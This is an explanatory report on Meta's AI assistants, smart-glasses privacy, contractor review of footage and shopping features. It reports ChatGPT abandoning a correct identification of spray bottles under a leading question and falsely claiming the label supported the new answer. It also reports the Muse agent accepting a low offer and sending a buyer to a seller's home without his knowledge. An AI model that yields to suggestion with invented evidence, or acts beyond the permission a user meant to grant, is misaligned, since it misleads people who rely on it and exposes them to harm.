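ChatGPT did much worse when people wanted it to speak up on its own. One man asked it to tell him when the label on a spice bottle came into view. It agreed, then said nothing the whole time he slowly turned the bottle. Another participant asked "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before finding it. When people asked whether it could describe things continuously, it said it could. Similarly, a participant in *Sighted by Default* pointed the camera at a door for a long time and got no reaction. Lu and colleagues'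 models mostly failed by answering too soon, but the result for the user is similar because neither kind of assistant can reliably speak at the right moment.

ChatGPT also answered some questions from what is usually true rather than from what the camera showed. When a participant asked how many calories were in some cartons of juice, it said that juice typically has 150 to 170 per serving, but these cartons had 35 or 100. It told someone facing a wooden door that the lift should be behind it, and when she asked why, it said it had assumed so from typical building layouts. Several times it asked blind people to read a label themselves, even after they had explained that they couldn't see.

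Zhang and colleagues compared the success rates of GPT-4o and two Chinese systems, the Zhipu app and an open model called VITA-1.5, on tasks including climbing stairs, reading a book and getting into a car. In English, GPT-4o completed 92.6% of the tasks, Zhipu 55.2% and VITA-1.5 53.3%. However, the testers were three sighted people wearing blindfolds.

That probably made the results look too good. In a second study, five visually impaired people and three blindfolded sighted people used Zhipu. On set tasks, the visually impaired participants had an average success rate of 79%, while the blindfolded participants succeeded every time. On tasks they chose themselves, the averages were 75% and 93%. The groups were tiny, but the gap may exist because blindfolded sighted people still know what a room usually looks like and how to point a camera.

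Most of the mistakes were spatial, as in the tests by Li and colleagues. GPT-4o described a cane on the left side of a room as being on the right. Zhipu told someone at the bottom of a staircase that they had reached the top and had a flat hallway ahead. Participants also reported trouble with noise, poor light and similar objects, such as different types of cup.

LifeInsight, a research system built for blind users, had a comparable success rate. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which 13 blind and low-vision people each used the system in six everyday scenarios. The system succeeded in 63 of 78 cases, or about 81%.

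In one of these studies, *NaviSense* (2025), visually impaired people searched for a milk carton, party cups and a packet of pasta using a new phone app, the photo-based service Be My AI, and Ray-Ban Meta glasses. They used the glasses through the "Hey Meta" command, which suggests they asked single questions rather than using Live AI. No published study appears to have tested Live AI itself with blind users, on either the glasses or the phone.

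### When people act on the answer straight away

An error rate of one in five matters much more when the user is about to swallow a pill or step off a kerb than when they are asking for a cathedral's date, where a mistake does no harm. The voice sounds confident even when an answer is wrong, so users can't tell from it which answers to doubt.

Asking again may not be a safe way to check a medicine, because the question itself can change a correct answer. Chang and colleagues recorded a participant holding two spray bottles, which ChatGPT correctly told her were both ruby grapefruit. When she asked if it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus, it changed its answer to peppermint citrus, claimed that the label said so, and apologised for its earlier "mistake". The same behaviour with two similar pill bottles could be dangerous. A neutral request, such as asking it to read out every word on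 the label, is safer than suggesting an answer, but someone who can't see the label still needs another way to check it.

A user turning an oven dial might ask the assistant to say when it reaches 180 degrees. Many of the models tested by Lu and colleagues would probably have answered at once, before the dial got there, while ChatGPT in Chang and colleagues' study might have stayed silent. Turning the dial a little at a time and asking for the current setting would work better, because these systems are much stronger on questions about the present.

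Crossing a road is the worst case because even a correct answer can arrive too late. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o took an average of 2.36 seconds to respond in English. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 33 metres in that time, and the assistant still has to finish speaking. In *Sighted by Default*, three of the seven participants who had used AI assistants called delay a main barrier to using them.

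The assistant would also have to warn people about dangers they hadn't asked about. Zhang and colleagues trained VITA-1.5 on 1,204 video clips labelled by level of danger and had it check the scene at regular intervals. Its accuracy at recognising risks rose from 26% to 62%, which is still far too low for use in traffic. Liu and colleagues found that current models had the most difficulty with unprompted warnings. Meta promised unprompted suggestions for the glasses in 2024 but did not mention them for the phone in May 2026.

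When live video starts, ChatGPT displays a warning not to rely on it for live navigation or for decisions that could affect health or safety. Chang and colleagues found that the message disappeared quickly and that screen readers couldn't read it, so the blind people who most needed it could miss it. Meta's help page for Live AI on the glasses contains no safety warning. It suggests using the feature for cooking, decorating and sightseeing, and does not mention medicines, appliances or roads. The general caution in the 2024 announcement applied to features still in testing.

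Meta's glasses also work with Be My Eyes, a service that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video call. Volunteers may not always be available and can make mistakes too, but they can call out "stop" without waiting for a question.

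## Muse Spark on Meta's glasses, and what happens to recordings

Meta's glasses had cameras, microphones and Live AI long before Muse Spark, so the new model did not by itself create new kinds of recordings. But Meta advertised Muse Spark as better at understanding what the wearer sees, and the glasses send pictures to Meta when the wearer asks about something in view.

### When the model reached the glasses

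Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) list Muse Spark under version 26 of the Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta software, which began reaching owners in the week of 29 June. That was almost seven weeks after Meta had promised the model "over the next few weeks". The notes for the previous version, from 14 May, do not mention Muse Spark. Some owners may have had the model earlier, since it runs on Meta's servers and may not need new software on the glasses. Android Central found one Reddit user who had received an update in May, but it seemed unrelated.

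By then Meta was already selling glasses that came with the model. The screenless Meta Glasses went on sale in 17 countries on 23 June for $299, according to iClarified's *Meta Launches $299 'Meta Glasses' Powered by Muse Spark AI* (2026). The release notes restrict several other features to particular countries but not Muse Spark, so the model was probably available beyond the United States and Canada by July.

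It is less clear whether Meta met its summer target for bringing Muse Spark to the Meta Ray-Ban Display. The release notes did not list Muse Spark for that model as of late July, when part of the summer remained.

Meta promised "smarter answers" on the glasses but gave no measurements. Android Central's *Why Meta's new smart AI glasses might not be for everyone* found no difference in features between the 2026 and 2025 glasses, so owners of a recent pair had little reason to replace it. Wearers comparing the assistant before and after the update may also credit Muse Spark with an older change. In March, a month before releasing the model, Meta began letting people in the United States and Canada interrupt the assistant on some glasses and ask follow-up questions without repeating "Hey Meta".

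### What happens to one spoken question

Suppose someone wearing Ray-Ban Meta glasses asks, "Hey Meta, how long should I boil an egg?" Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), in effect since 22 July 2025, covers what happens to the sound:

1. The glasses detect the wake phrase and record the question, along with any background sound. If a friend is talking nearby, the friend's voice is in the recording too.
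2. Meta turns the recording into a text transcript and collects related data, such as the hardware version and the length of the audio.
3. The assistant answers, and Meta stores the recording and transcript by default for up to a year.
4. Meta may use them to improve its products, including by training its speech technology. Software and trained reviewers both process them. Meta changes the pitch of the voice before a reviewer hears it.
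5. The wearer can delete the recording and transcript sooner in the Meta AI app, after which Meta stops using them.

Changing the pitch makes a voice harder to recognise but does not remove a name or address that someone says aloud. Meta promises not to use a deleted recording again, but deletion would not undo any training Meta had already done with it.

Meta also keeps recordings that the wearer started by accident. It deletes these within 90 days of detecting a "false wake", but any it doesn't detect can presumably stay for the full year, like any other recording.

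Hamburg's data protection regulator published the most detailed outside check, a 53-page report, on 10 September 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, the investigators took apart a 2023 pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses and examined the companion app on an Android phone. The app kept a timestamped log of every voice command, including the text of the assistant's replies. Meta encrypts the glasses' memory chip and most of the app's traffic, so the investigators could not read them or independently confirm everything the glasses send. The one channel they could decrypt carried technical details that identify the phone.

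Deleting a question takes more work than a wearer would expect from the notice. Clearing the chat history leaves the question in a separate Voice Activity Log, in a different menu, so the wearer has to delete it twice. The app had no button for deleting all chats at once until spring 2026.

The investigators also found a setting, several menus deep, that stops Meta from storing new voice recordings but leaves existing ones in place. Meta's notice describes such a choice only for the older Ray-Ban Stories, where turning storage off also keeps recordings away from reviewers. The choices for newer glasses may depend on the country, so owners outside Germany may not have this setting.

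### A photo for one question, video for Live AI

The assistant takes a photograph in one feature and keeps the camera on in another, which is why accounts of it differ. UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* explains that a single question like "what kind of plant is this?" captures one frame. In a Live AI session, according to Meta's help page, the camera and microphone stay on so that answers come faster and fit what the wearer is looking at. The model probably still works from a sample of the video, as live assistants generally do.

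At first, wearers had to say "look and tell me" to get an answer about what was in front of them. Since late 2024, the assistant has decided from the wording of a question whether it needs a picture. This is more convenient, but a misheard phrase can make the glasses take an unwanted picture.

Meta handles saved photos and videos differently. According to UploadVR, Meta and its contractors don't view the pictures that owners take for their own gallery, and Meta doesn't train AI on them. Meta gave a similar assurance in a July 2026 Q&A about the glasses, but said that once an owner chooses to use a picture with Meta AI, it treats the picture like other content shared there.

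| What the wearer does | What the camera captures | How long Meta keeps it | Whether people may review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a question that needs no picture | Nothing | Sound and transcript for up to a year by default | Yes |
| Asks about something in view | One frame | Sound as above; the voice notice gives no limit for the picture | Yes, some of them |
| Starts Live AI | Camera on until the wearer pauses or stops | The help page gives no limit for the video | Yes, some video clips |
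| Takes a photo or video to keep | The photo or video | On the glasses, then on the phone if the owner imports it | No, unless the owner shares it with Meta AI |

The missing limits matter most for Live AI. A ten-minute session in a kitchen could show Meta the post on the table, the medicines on a shelf and everyone who walked through. Meta's help page explains how to delete a session's transcript but not whether that also deletes the video.

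### Why these rules may not apply to the phone

The voice notice covers "Meta Wearable Products", so the one-year limit, the 90-day limit for false wakes and the changed pitch may not apply to the same conversation held in the Meta AI app on a phone. The app is both an assistant and the place where owners manage their glasses, so a privacy setting inside it may cover only one of the two.

The main uncertainties about Live AI on the phone are how long Meta keeps the camera images and whether people review them. Meta's answer to a lawsuit over the glasses suggests that review is possible. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that Meta may review Meta AI users' data to improve its products, and the statement wasn't limited to the glasses. Until Meta states otherwise, the cautious assumption is that a reviewer could see whatever the phone's camera shows during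 a session.

A phone has one advantage for bystanders, who are more likely to notice someone holding up a phone than someone wearing ordinary-looking glasses.

### What the contractors saw

On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Kenya were looking at very private footage from Meta's glasses. The newspapers worked with Naipanoi Lepapa, a freelance journalist based in Kenya, and interviewed more than 30 people at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi that labelled data for Meta. Several of them worked with images, video or speech for Meta's AI systems, while others had worked on different projects.

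According to UploadVR, the workers described seeing people using the toilet, changing clothes, having sex and watching pornography. Other footage showed bank cards and sensitive documents. Part of their job was to rate whether the assistant's answers were accurate and useful, which required viewing the footage the assistant had received. Workers could not bring recording devices into the building.

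Meta replied that it first filters images to protect privacy, for example by blurring faces and number plates. The workers agreed that a filter existed but said it sometimes failed. Outlook India's *Meta AI Glasses Showed Sensitive Bank Details, Naked People, Porn To Workers* reports that workers could still see faces and bank cards, and that strict non-disclosure agreements discouraged them from speaking out. Even when the filter works, blurring a face would give little privacy to someone filmed in the bathroom, since the body and the room remain visible.

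The workers' accounts are good evidence that such footage reached reviewers, because several people described the same kinds of material and Meta acknowledged that it uses human review. But the accounts can't show how common such footage was, because reviewers remember shocking images better than the many ordinary ones they see.

UploadVR blames accidental activation for much of the problem. The Hamburg investigators found it rare in their tests. Only similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis" caused false starts, and the glasses usually detected the mistake and stopped. Both findings can be true because Meta has so many customers. At a hypothetical rate of one unwanted picture per wearer per year, two million wearers would send Meta about 5,500 pictures a day. Some wearers may also have asked a question on purpose without thinking about who might see the picture.

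The investigators also found that the wake phrase almost never worked unless the wearer said it, probably because of the placement of the five microphones. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's explanation for the failed demonstration at Connect in 2025, which was that loudspeakers had started Live AI on glasses throughout the building. A powerful sound system may be able to trigger the glasses even though a person talking nearby usually can't.

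Other technology companies also have people review conversations with their assistants. After newspapers reported in 2019 that contractors were hearing intimate conversations through Siri, Apple began asking users to opt in to human review. Google lets Gemini users opt out. UploadVR wrote that Meta AI offered no way to opt out. Glasses can also record scenes at home that a speaker or a phone in a pocket would not.

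### The end of the contract, and the lawsuits

Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation, according to a BBC report cited in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* (2026) reported that Sama gave 1,108 workers six days' notice. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove that Meta acted because the workers had spoken to journalists.

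Human review continued after one contract ended. In August, after a new Guardian investigation, Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026) warned owners that contractors could review footage they sent to Meta AI. Meta told Fortune in September that it might review such data and that it took steps to remove identifying information.

The British data protection regulator wrote to Meta asking for answers after the Swedish report, and Kenyan authorities opened an inquiry. In March, owners of the glasses sued Meta in a federal court in California. They argue that Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors who labelled them for AI development.

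The plaintiffs widened the case on 31 August to include people who never bought the glasses but appeared in someone else's recordings. The plaintiffs argue that a bystander who sees the glasses and agrees to a picture has not agreed to have strangers overseas inspect it, because Meta never told bystanders this could happen. Hong notes that nobody has proved the allegations in court, and Meta denies them.

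On 12 August, the human rights organisation HateAid (2026) filed a criminal complaint with prosecutors in Frankfurt, Germany, against the managements of Meta's Irish hardware company, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers, including the opticians Fielmann and Apollo-Optik. HateAid argues that selling the glasses breaks a German law on privacy in telecommunications and digital services, and it wants a ban on sales of the second-generation Wayfarer. The complaint is a request for an investigation and does not establish that anyone broke the law.

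### Why the recording light is often off

Meta's main protection for bystanders is a white light on the front of the frame. Meta made it larger and added a blinking pattern for the Ray-Ban Meta in 2023. Irish officials had questioned whether the earlier light gave people enough warning, according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS.

The light on Meta's glasses warns people that the wearer is saving a photo or video. According to Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025), it stays off when wearers use the camera for AI features. The only exception is the first generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, whose hardware turns the light on whenever the camera is working. On later models, the light presumably stays off throughout a Live AI session.

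Meta argues that people would stop noticing a light that blinked all the time, and that bystanders care more about a photo the wearer may share than about one taken to translate a menu. For AI features, it promises to remove "key identifiable information" instead.

The first part of this argument is plausible, since people get used to warnings. The reports from Nairobi weaken the second part. A picture taken to answer a single question may never appear in the wearer's gallery, but a contractor can see it. Someone in the background may mind that more than appearing in a stranger's holiday photos.

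Meta's public statements about the light have not always made the exception clear. In response to the Swedish investigation, Meta said the light always came on when the glasses captured imagery, and UploadVR accepted this as true. Meta's own paper from the year before contradicts this claim, as do the Hamburg tests. In those tests, when a wearer asked about their surroundings, the light stayed off on the second-generation glasses and glowed only dimly on the 2023 pair.

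Meta also says it tested the light extensively to make it visible during the day. The Hamburg investigators found it practically invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. Indoors, people could see it if they were close to the wearer and looking straight at the frame. The investigators thought the second-generation light was somewhat easier to see during video recording because it switches fully off between flashes, while the older one only dims.

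These tests established when someone could see the light, but not whether passers-by notice it or know what it means. Finding that out would need an experiment with people who hadn't been told to look for it. In its *Smart glasses*, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, judged such lights insufficient because they have a short range and are absent during some uses. A CNIL survey found in January 2026 that 67% of respondents considered smart glasses a threat to privacy, according to UODO's *Smart glasses*, a leaflet from Poland's regulator. The survey result concerns the glasses in general rather than the light.

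### Covering or removing the light

Some owners try to hide the light to record in secret. A sensor beside it checks for this, and the camera won't take photos or videos while the light is covered. The Hamburg investigators got around the check in two ways. Certain stickers and paints blocked the light from view but let enough daylight reach the sensor. The glasses also checked only at the start of a video, so a wearer could begin recording and then cover the light.

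Meta wrote in its July answers that people were no longer just taping over the light but had begun modifying or destroying it. It had updated the glasses to disable the camera when they detect such tampering, and according to Android Central the camera then stays off permanently. Meta also said it removes advertisements, posts and Marketplace listings for tampering services, suspends accounts that offer them and takes sellers to court. The Hamburg team did at least part of its testing before that update, so some of the weaknesses it found may no longer exist.

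Meta rejected adding a warning sound. The wearer hears a shutter click, but Meta considers it impractical to make one loud enough for people at a distance to hear. It also pointed out that some phones and action cameras have no recording light. That comparison is weaker for a camera that looks like a pair of sunglasses, because a phone held up to take a picture is easier to notice.

None of these protections covers AI features on newer glasses, because no light shows when those features are in use. A wearer can discreetly get an answer about a stranger in front of them without using a sticker to cover a light.

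### Who is responsible for the people in the picture

The Hamburg regulator concluded that wearers share legal responsibility with Meta. European data protection law exempts purely personal activities, such as filming a grandchild's birthday. The regulator argues that this exemption often won't cover someone who uses the glasses on a train, where they can record strangers without their knowledge. The wearer then needs a legal basis for processing those people's data.

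Consent could legally justify filming bystanders, as could a legitimate interest that outweighs their rights. But people can consent only if they know who is filming and why, and they can't learn that from a dim light. The regulator thought a claim of legitimate interest would usually fail because the recording is so easy to miss. It made a possible exception for blind and low-vision wearers, who may need the camera to get around and whose cane or guide dog can make their situation clear to others, though each case would still need its own assessment. Meta had given 15,000 pairs of the glasses to visually impaired adults in Ireland that July.

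Meta trains its AI on European users' conversations with the assistant unless they object. The regulator argues that once a wearer leaves training on, the recording is no longer only for private use, and the wearer and Meta become jointly responsible for it. Neither would normally have a valid legal reason to use a bystander's face or voice.

Meta can cite a May 2025 decision by a court in Cologne, which allowed it to train AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users. The Hamburg regulator thinks the glasses are different because those users had accounts, had chosen to publish their posts and could object beforehand, unlike people who walk past someone wearing the glasses.

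The regulator's report is a legal assessment, so a court could disagree with it. It also doesn't directly cover Live AI, which Meta offers on the glasses only in North America. Part of the reasoning could apply to a phone in Europe, because training on a stranger's face raises the same problem whichever camera captured it. The argument about hidden recording would be weaker for a phone.

South Africa's Information Regulator met Meta in September 2026 and said that no single South African law regulates camera glasses (van Rooyen, 2026, *Meta met Information Regulator over its camera glasses*). At the end of October, US senators asked Meta how it was reducing the privacy risks of its glasses (Dent, 2026, *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses*) and whether images of strangers were being used to train AI (Komando, 2026, *Smart glasses may be feeding your face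 to AI*).

### The plan for facial recognition

The glasses already detect when a face is present so they can blur it. Facial recognition also compares the face with stored ones to identify the person, so a wearer could look at a stranger and learn their name.

In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to add facial recognition to its glasses, possibly within the year, according to EPIC's *Senators Demand Answers on Meta’s Plans for Facial Recognition ‘Smart’ Glasses* (2026). Senators Ed Markey, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden wrote to Zuckerberg on 17 March. In the letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they asked how Meta would get consent from everyone whose face the glasses captured, including bystanders, and gave the company until 6 April to reply.

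Researchers then found signs that Meta had gone beyond planning face recognition. On 4 June, WIRED journalists Mehrotra and Cameron (2026) reported in *Privacy concerns grow as security researchers allege Meta’s smart glasses contain code* that Meta had quietly added face-recognition code. According to PPC Land, WIRED and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that someone could manually switch on the software to identify people the glasses had seen before. Meta changed the software in late June so that this no longer worked.

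Meta gave a different account that month, saying it had explored tools for recognising people the wearer already knows but had not put the feature into active development while it considered privacy and social concerns, according to MacRumors' *Meta Launches Its Own $299 Smart Glasses Ahead of Apple's Debut* (2026). An abandoned prototype left in the app could explain both accounts. Still, the code worked when someone switched it on, so the feature was closer to finished than "explored" suggests.

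The Hamburg investigators may have found traces of the same project. The app contained database tables with names such as "face" and "face_group", which would suit a system that sorts pictures by person. The tables were empty, and the investigators found no sign that the glasses were identifying anyone. They may have tested an earlier or later version than the one WIRED described.

In the Japanese version of its July answers, Meta did not mention facial recognition or explain that the light stays off for AI features on newer glasses. If Meta turned on facial recognition in Europe, both the company and the wearer would face much stricter rules, because the law prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless a narrow exception applies.

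## Shopping mode: Marketplace listings and web results together

When Meta launched shopping mode in April 2026, it presented the feature mainly as a source of ideas. People could ask Meta AI what to wear, how to style a room or what to buy for someone they knew, and Meta promised suggestions from the creators and communities they already followed. *Meta Introduces Muse Spark to Strengthen AI Across Its Products* (Roche, 2026) described it more practically, as a way to compare prices and get product suggestions.

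Meta had also planned shopping mode as a way to bring customers to businesses. In January, Zuckerberg told analysts that new shopping tools would help people find the right products from the businesses in Meta's catalogue, according to EcommerceBytes' *Facebook Founder Sees Agentic Shopping as an Ecommerce Opportunity*. The May update added listings from Facebook Marketplace, where people sell things, often second-hand, to others nearby. Meta (2026) reports more than 3.5 million new listings a day in the United States and Canada.

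Meta has not said how many people use shopping mode. In July Zuckerberg reported that 60% more people were using Meta AI each day than before Muse Spark, but he did not separate shopping from other uses.

### One request, step by step

A user might ask shopping mode for a used desk under $150 within ten miles. Meta has described what the user sees but not how the system produces it, so several of the steps below are inferences from how product search usually works.

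| Step | What happens to the request | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret | The model picks out the item, the condition, the price limit and the distance | Inferred |
| Search | Meta AI looks through nearby Marketplace listings and products from across the internet | Documented |
| Merge | Software converts both sets of results to a common form and removes duplicates | Inferred; Meta documents only that the results appear together |
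| Rank | The system decides which desks to show first | Inferred |
| Show | The user sees the products, with a map of where each one is | Documented |
| Refine | The user narrows the results by price, style or distance | Documented |

The first step is difficult because the request is ambiguous. If the system treats "used" as a strict condition, it has to exclude nearly all the new desks that Meta wanted to show alongside the second-hand ones, but if "used" is only a preference, it can include a cheap new desk that the user might like better. "Within ten miles" is also unclear for a desk that a shop delivers, since the warehouse may be 500 miles away but the user doesn't have to travel.

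The search also has to cope with the way people write listings. A seller may call the desk a "study table" or just write "moving, must go" under a photo. A search for the word "desk" would miss both. Many search systems therefore turn the request and each listing into lists of numbers, called vectors, and measure how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the vector for the request and d is the vector for a listing. "Desk" and "study table" have similar vectors because people use the words in similar ways. A multimodal model can also represent a listing's photo as a vector, so it could find a desk even if the seller's text never says what the item is.

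For products on the web, shopping mode needs current prices and stock. In the autumn, Meta rewrote its commercial terms to let its software crawl the websites of businesses that use its products, collect their content and return for updates. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's new terms let it crawl business websites to train AI*, points out that the wording also covers training Meta's products and that a business can refuse only by giving up Meta's business tools. News publishers feared that Meta would take their articles. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called reports that the terms would allow this "false", and Meta said it wanted product details from shopping sites. After the complaints, Meta delayed the terms from 30 October to 20 November, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta delays its AI terms to November 20*. Meta has not linked the terms to shopping mode.

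Narrowing the distance can change the results more than people expect, because halving the search radius cuts the area to a quarter. If 40 suitable desks were spread evenly within ten miles of the user, only about ten would be within five miles.

Browsing a furniture brand with @ would help someone who already likes its style, but it would probably turn up new desks only.

### Why used and new goods are hard to rank together

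A search engine can order identical new products by price because the buyer gets the same thing from every shop. A used desk and a new one differ in condition, in how they reach the buyer and in what happens if something is wrong. One way to put them on the same scale is to estimate the full cost:

C = P + T + qL

P is the price, T is the cost of getting the desk home, q is the chance that the desk is unsuitable, and L is the money lost if it is. The numbers here are invented.

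| | Used desk from a neighbour | New desk from a website |
|---|---|---|
| Price (P) | $80 | $140 |
| Transport or delivery (T) | $25 | $20 |
| Chance that it is unsuitable (q) | 20% | 10% |
| Loss if it is (L) | $80, no returns | $30 return postage |
| Full cost (C) | $121 | $163 |

The used desk is cheaper even after allowing for the risk of getting a bad one, and would stay cheaper until that risk reached about 73%. The new desk's listed price is within the user's $150 limit, but the total with delivery is over it. Meta has not said whether its filter uses the listed price or the total.

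The numbers q and L are difficult to estimate. A shop's product page describes every copy of a desk, but a used desk's condition depends on its history, and the main evidence is a few photos and the seller's word. The assistant could look for scratches in the photos, but it can't see a side the seller didn't photograph. The loss depends on when the buyer pays. If the desk wobbles, a buyer who checks it before paying loses only the trip, while one who pays in advance may lose the whole $80.

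Since March, Meta AI has summarised a seller's listing history, the types of item they usually sell and their rating at the top of their Marketplace profile. A rating from very few buyers is hard to use in a ranking. A common solution is to start every seller at an average score and let real ratings gradually outweigh it. If every seller starts with the equivalent of ten ratings of 4.5, a seller with two ratings of 5 gets 4.58, while a seller with 200 ratings averaging 4.7 gets 4.69 and ranks higher despite the lower raw average. Meta has not said whether shopping mode uses ratings at all.

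Meta AI may also have helped write the listing. Sellers can upload photos and have it draft the description and suggest a price based on similar items nearby, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Marketplace Sales Now Aided By Meta AI*. It can also offer shipping on their behalf. The drafted descriptions should make listings easier to compare, because more of them will state the same details in the same way. But if Meta AI mistakes a laminate desk for oak and the seller doesn't correct it, buyers who asked for oak could see the desk in their results, priced as oak.

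### When the cheapest desk is a fake

A dishonest seller who has no desk to sell can list one at any price without losing money. Sorting by lowest price can therefore bring fraudulent listings to the top even when they are rare. If four of 200 local desk listings are fake and priced below all the others, they make up only 2% of the listings but half of the first eight results.

Removing unusually cheap listings would also hide some real bargains, since people who are moving house often price furniture low to sell it quickly. A better system would combine the price with other signs of a scam, such as a new account, photos that appear in other listings, or a request for payment before the buyer has seen the item. The request for payment usually comes in messages between buyer and seller, after the system has ranked the listings.

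Meta presented its seller summaries as a way to build trust, and they give buyers some information to check. They are less useful against scammers who open a new account for each fraud or take over a reputable seller's account. Showing a stranger's listing beside a well-known shop's product may also make the listing seem more trustworthy. A buyer who finds a desk through shopping mode still needs to see it before paying.

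### Could people buy inside the Meta AI app?

The Mainstream's *Meta rolls out Muse Spark AI model in India* reported that the new shopping feature let users buy products directly through the Meta AI app. Meta's May update does not support this. It describes searching, narrowing the results, browsing and scrolling, but does not mention a basket, a payment method or an order.

The report was probably mistaken. The publication is Indian and said shopping mode had not yet reached India, so its readers could not have tried a checkout there. Meta would also have had good reason to advertise a checkout feature. Four months later, when it launched an assistant that could make payments, it described the payment system in detail.

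Meta was adding a checkout elsewhere, in Facebook ads, which may have caused some confusion. Stripe, the payments company, says a "Buy now" button in the ads opens a checkout without sending the buyer to another site and uses payment details saved with Meta. Businesses have to switch it on. Stripe expected similar purchases on other Meta services and named Instagram ads as an example, but did not name the Meta AI app.

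Based on Meta's description of shopping mode, the user most likely finishes the purchase elsewhere, on the shop's website for a new desk or by messaging the seller for a used one.

### How Muse buys things

Muse, Meta's separate agent app, can complete a purchase. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent with its own browser that can fill in forms and come back when it needs approval. A user who wanted a new desk from an online shop would go through roughly these steps:

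1. The user describes the desk, and Muse looks for it. Its sources include the product catalogue of Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, according to Vaizle's *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts*.
2. Muse goes through the shop's checkout and shows the user the total in the chat.
3. The user approves or refuses.
4. If the user approves, Muse pays through Link, Stripe's digital wallet.

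More than a million businesses accept Link directly, and Muse can pay them with a payment method the customer has already saved. For other shops, Stripe creates a virtual card that works once and only for the approved purchase. Muse never receives the real card number, and the virtual card number would be useless to anyone who later stole the shop's records.

Link also covers eligible purchases against loss and damage, refunds some price drops and guarantees returns, which reduces L in the formula for a new desk. None of these protections apply to a used desk bought from a neighbour for cash.

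Meta kept the approval step when it brought Muse to the United Kingdom in November. Each purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Connecting to a shop, reading an inbox and spending money each require separate permission. The approval step helps protect people from unwanted purchases, but someone who checks only the total may still approve a desk that is too wide for the room.

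Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by late October, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). That figure does not measure purchases. Some Canadians evidently had access, perhaps on the web or through WhatsApp, although the app was missing from Canada's App Store in early November.

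### The keyboard sale in Toronto

Matt Robb of Toronto was using Muse to help sell a keyboard on Marketplace in late September. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that Muse accepted a very low offer and sent the buyer to his building without his knowledge. Robb was out, but Muse's message suggested he was at home. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

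EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reported that Robb had turned on a setting that let Muse reply to Marketplace messages, and that he expected it to ask again before arranging a visit. Meta responded that Muse usually asks for permission.

The Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange, so the account doesn't depend on Robb's memory alone. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it does reveal a gap in Meta's main safeguard. The approval rule stops Muse from spending a user's money without asking, but a seller can also lose money if Muse agrees to a low price, and can't take back a home address once a stranger has it. Marketplace sales involve both, so a seller who gives Muse standing permission to answer messages also lets it agree to prices and share an address.

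### How Meta could earn money from shopping mode

In its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta reported $59.4 billion in advertising revenue from its apps, about 98% of its total revenue of $60.8 billion. Someone who tells Meta AI what they want, what they will pay and where they live gives Meta the information an advertiser would want.

Meta does not appear to have announced paid placement in shopping mode or a commission on what people buy after using it. Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, checked the companies' own pages on 6 December and listed ads in ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot but none in Meta AI chats.

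Meta has plans for commissions elsewhere. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li described a Facebook test in which creators tag products from participating shops and earn a commission on sales. Meta had begun a similar test on Instagram. Li also saw an opportunity to help people discover and buy products within Meta's services as it added more AI. Ads that brands run with creators were already bringing in money at an annual rate of $10 billion, more than double the rate a year earlier.

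These arrangements could affect shopping mode even if it shows no ads. When the assistant suggests a desk from a creator's post, or a user types @ and a creator's name, the creator may have a financial reason for recommending the product. The label on the original post might disclose this, but Meta did not say in May whether shopping mode repeats such labels.

In July, Zuckerberg said that Meta would charge for its personal and business agents through subscriptions and volume-based pricing. He expected more of these products to become like Meta's ad system, in which businesses pay only when Meta gets results for them. He wasn't talking about shopping mode, but a shopping assistant would be an obvious place to charge for results.

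A simple version would rank each product by what Meta could expect to earn from showing it:

expected payment = payment per sale × chance of a sale

A shop that pays Meta $12 per sale and has a 1% chance of making one is worth 12 cents each time Meta shows its desk. A shop that pays $5 and has a 4% chance is worth 20 cents, so the better match would rank higher even though it pays less per sale. The neighbour's $80 desk earns Meta no commission, so ranking on expected payment alone would put it last, even if it was what the user had asked for. There is no evidence that Meta ranks products this way, and an assistant that never found good used desks would soon lose its users. But a mixed list gives Meta a conflict of interest that a list of private sellers would not.

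### What Meta does with the conversation

Meta can earn money from a shopping request even if the shopper buys nothing. Since 16 December 2025, it has used people's conversations with Meta AI, typed or spoken, to choose the posts and ads they see in its apps. Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. By the same logic, someone who asks for a used desk might later see ads for office chairs on Instagram.

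Meta says it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads. This rule is hard to apply to shopping because a request for a product, such as a shower seat, can also suggest something about the buyer's health. Meta's announcement did not explain how it treats such requests.

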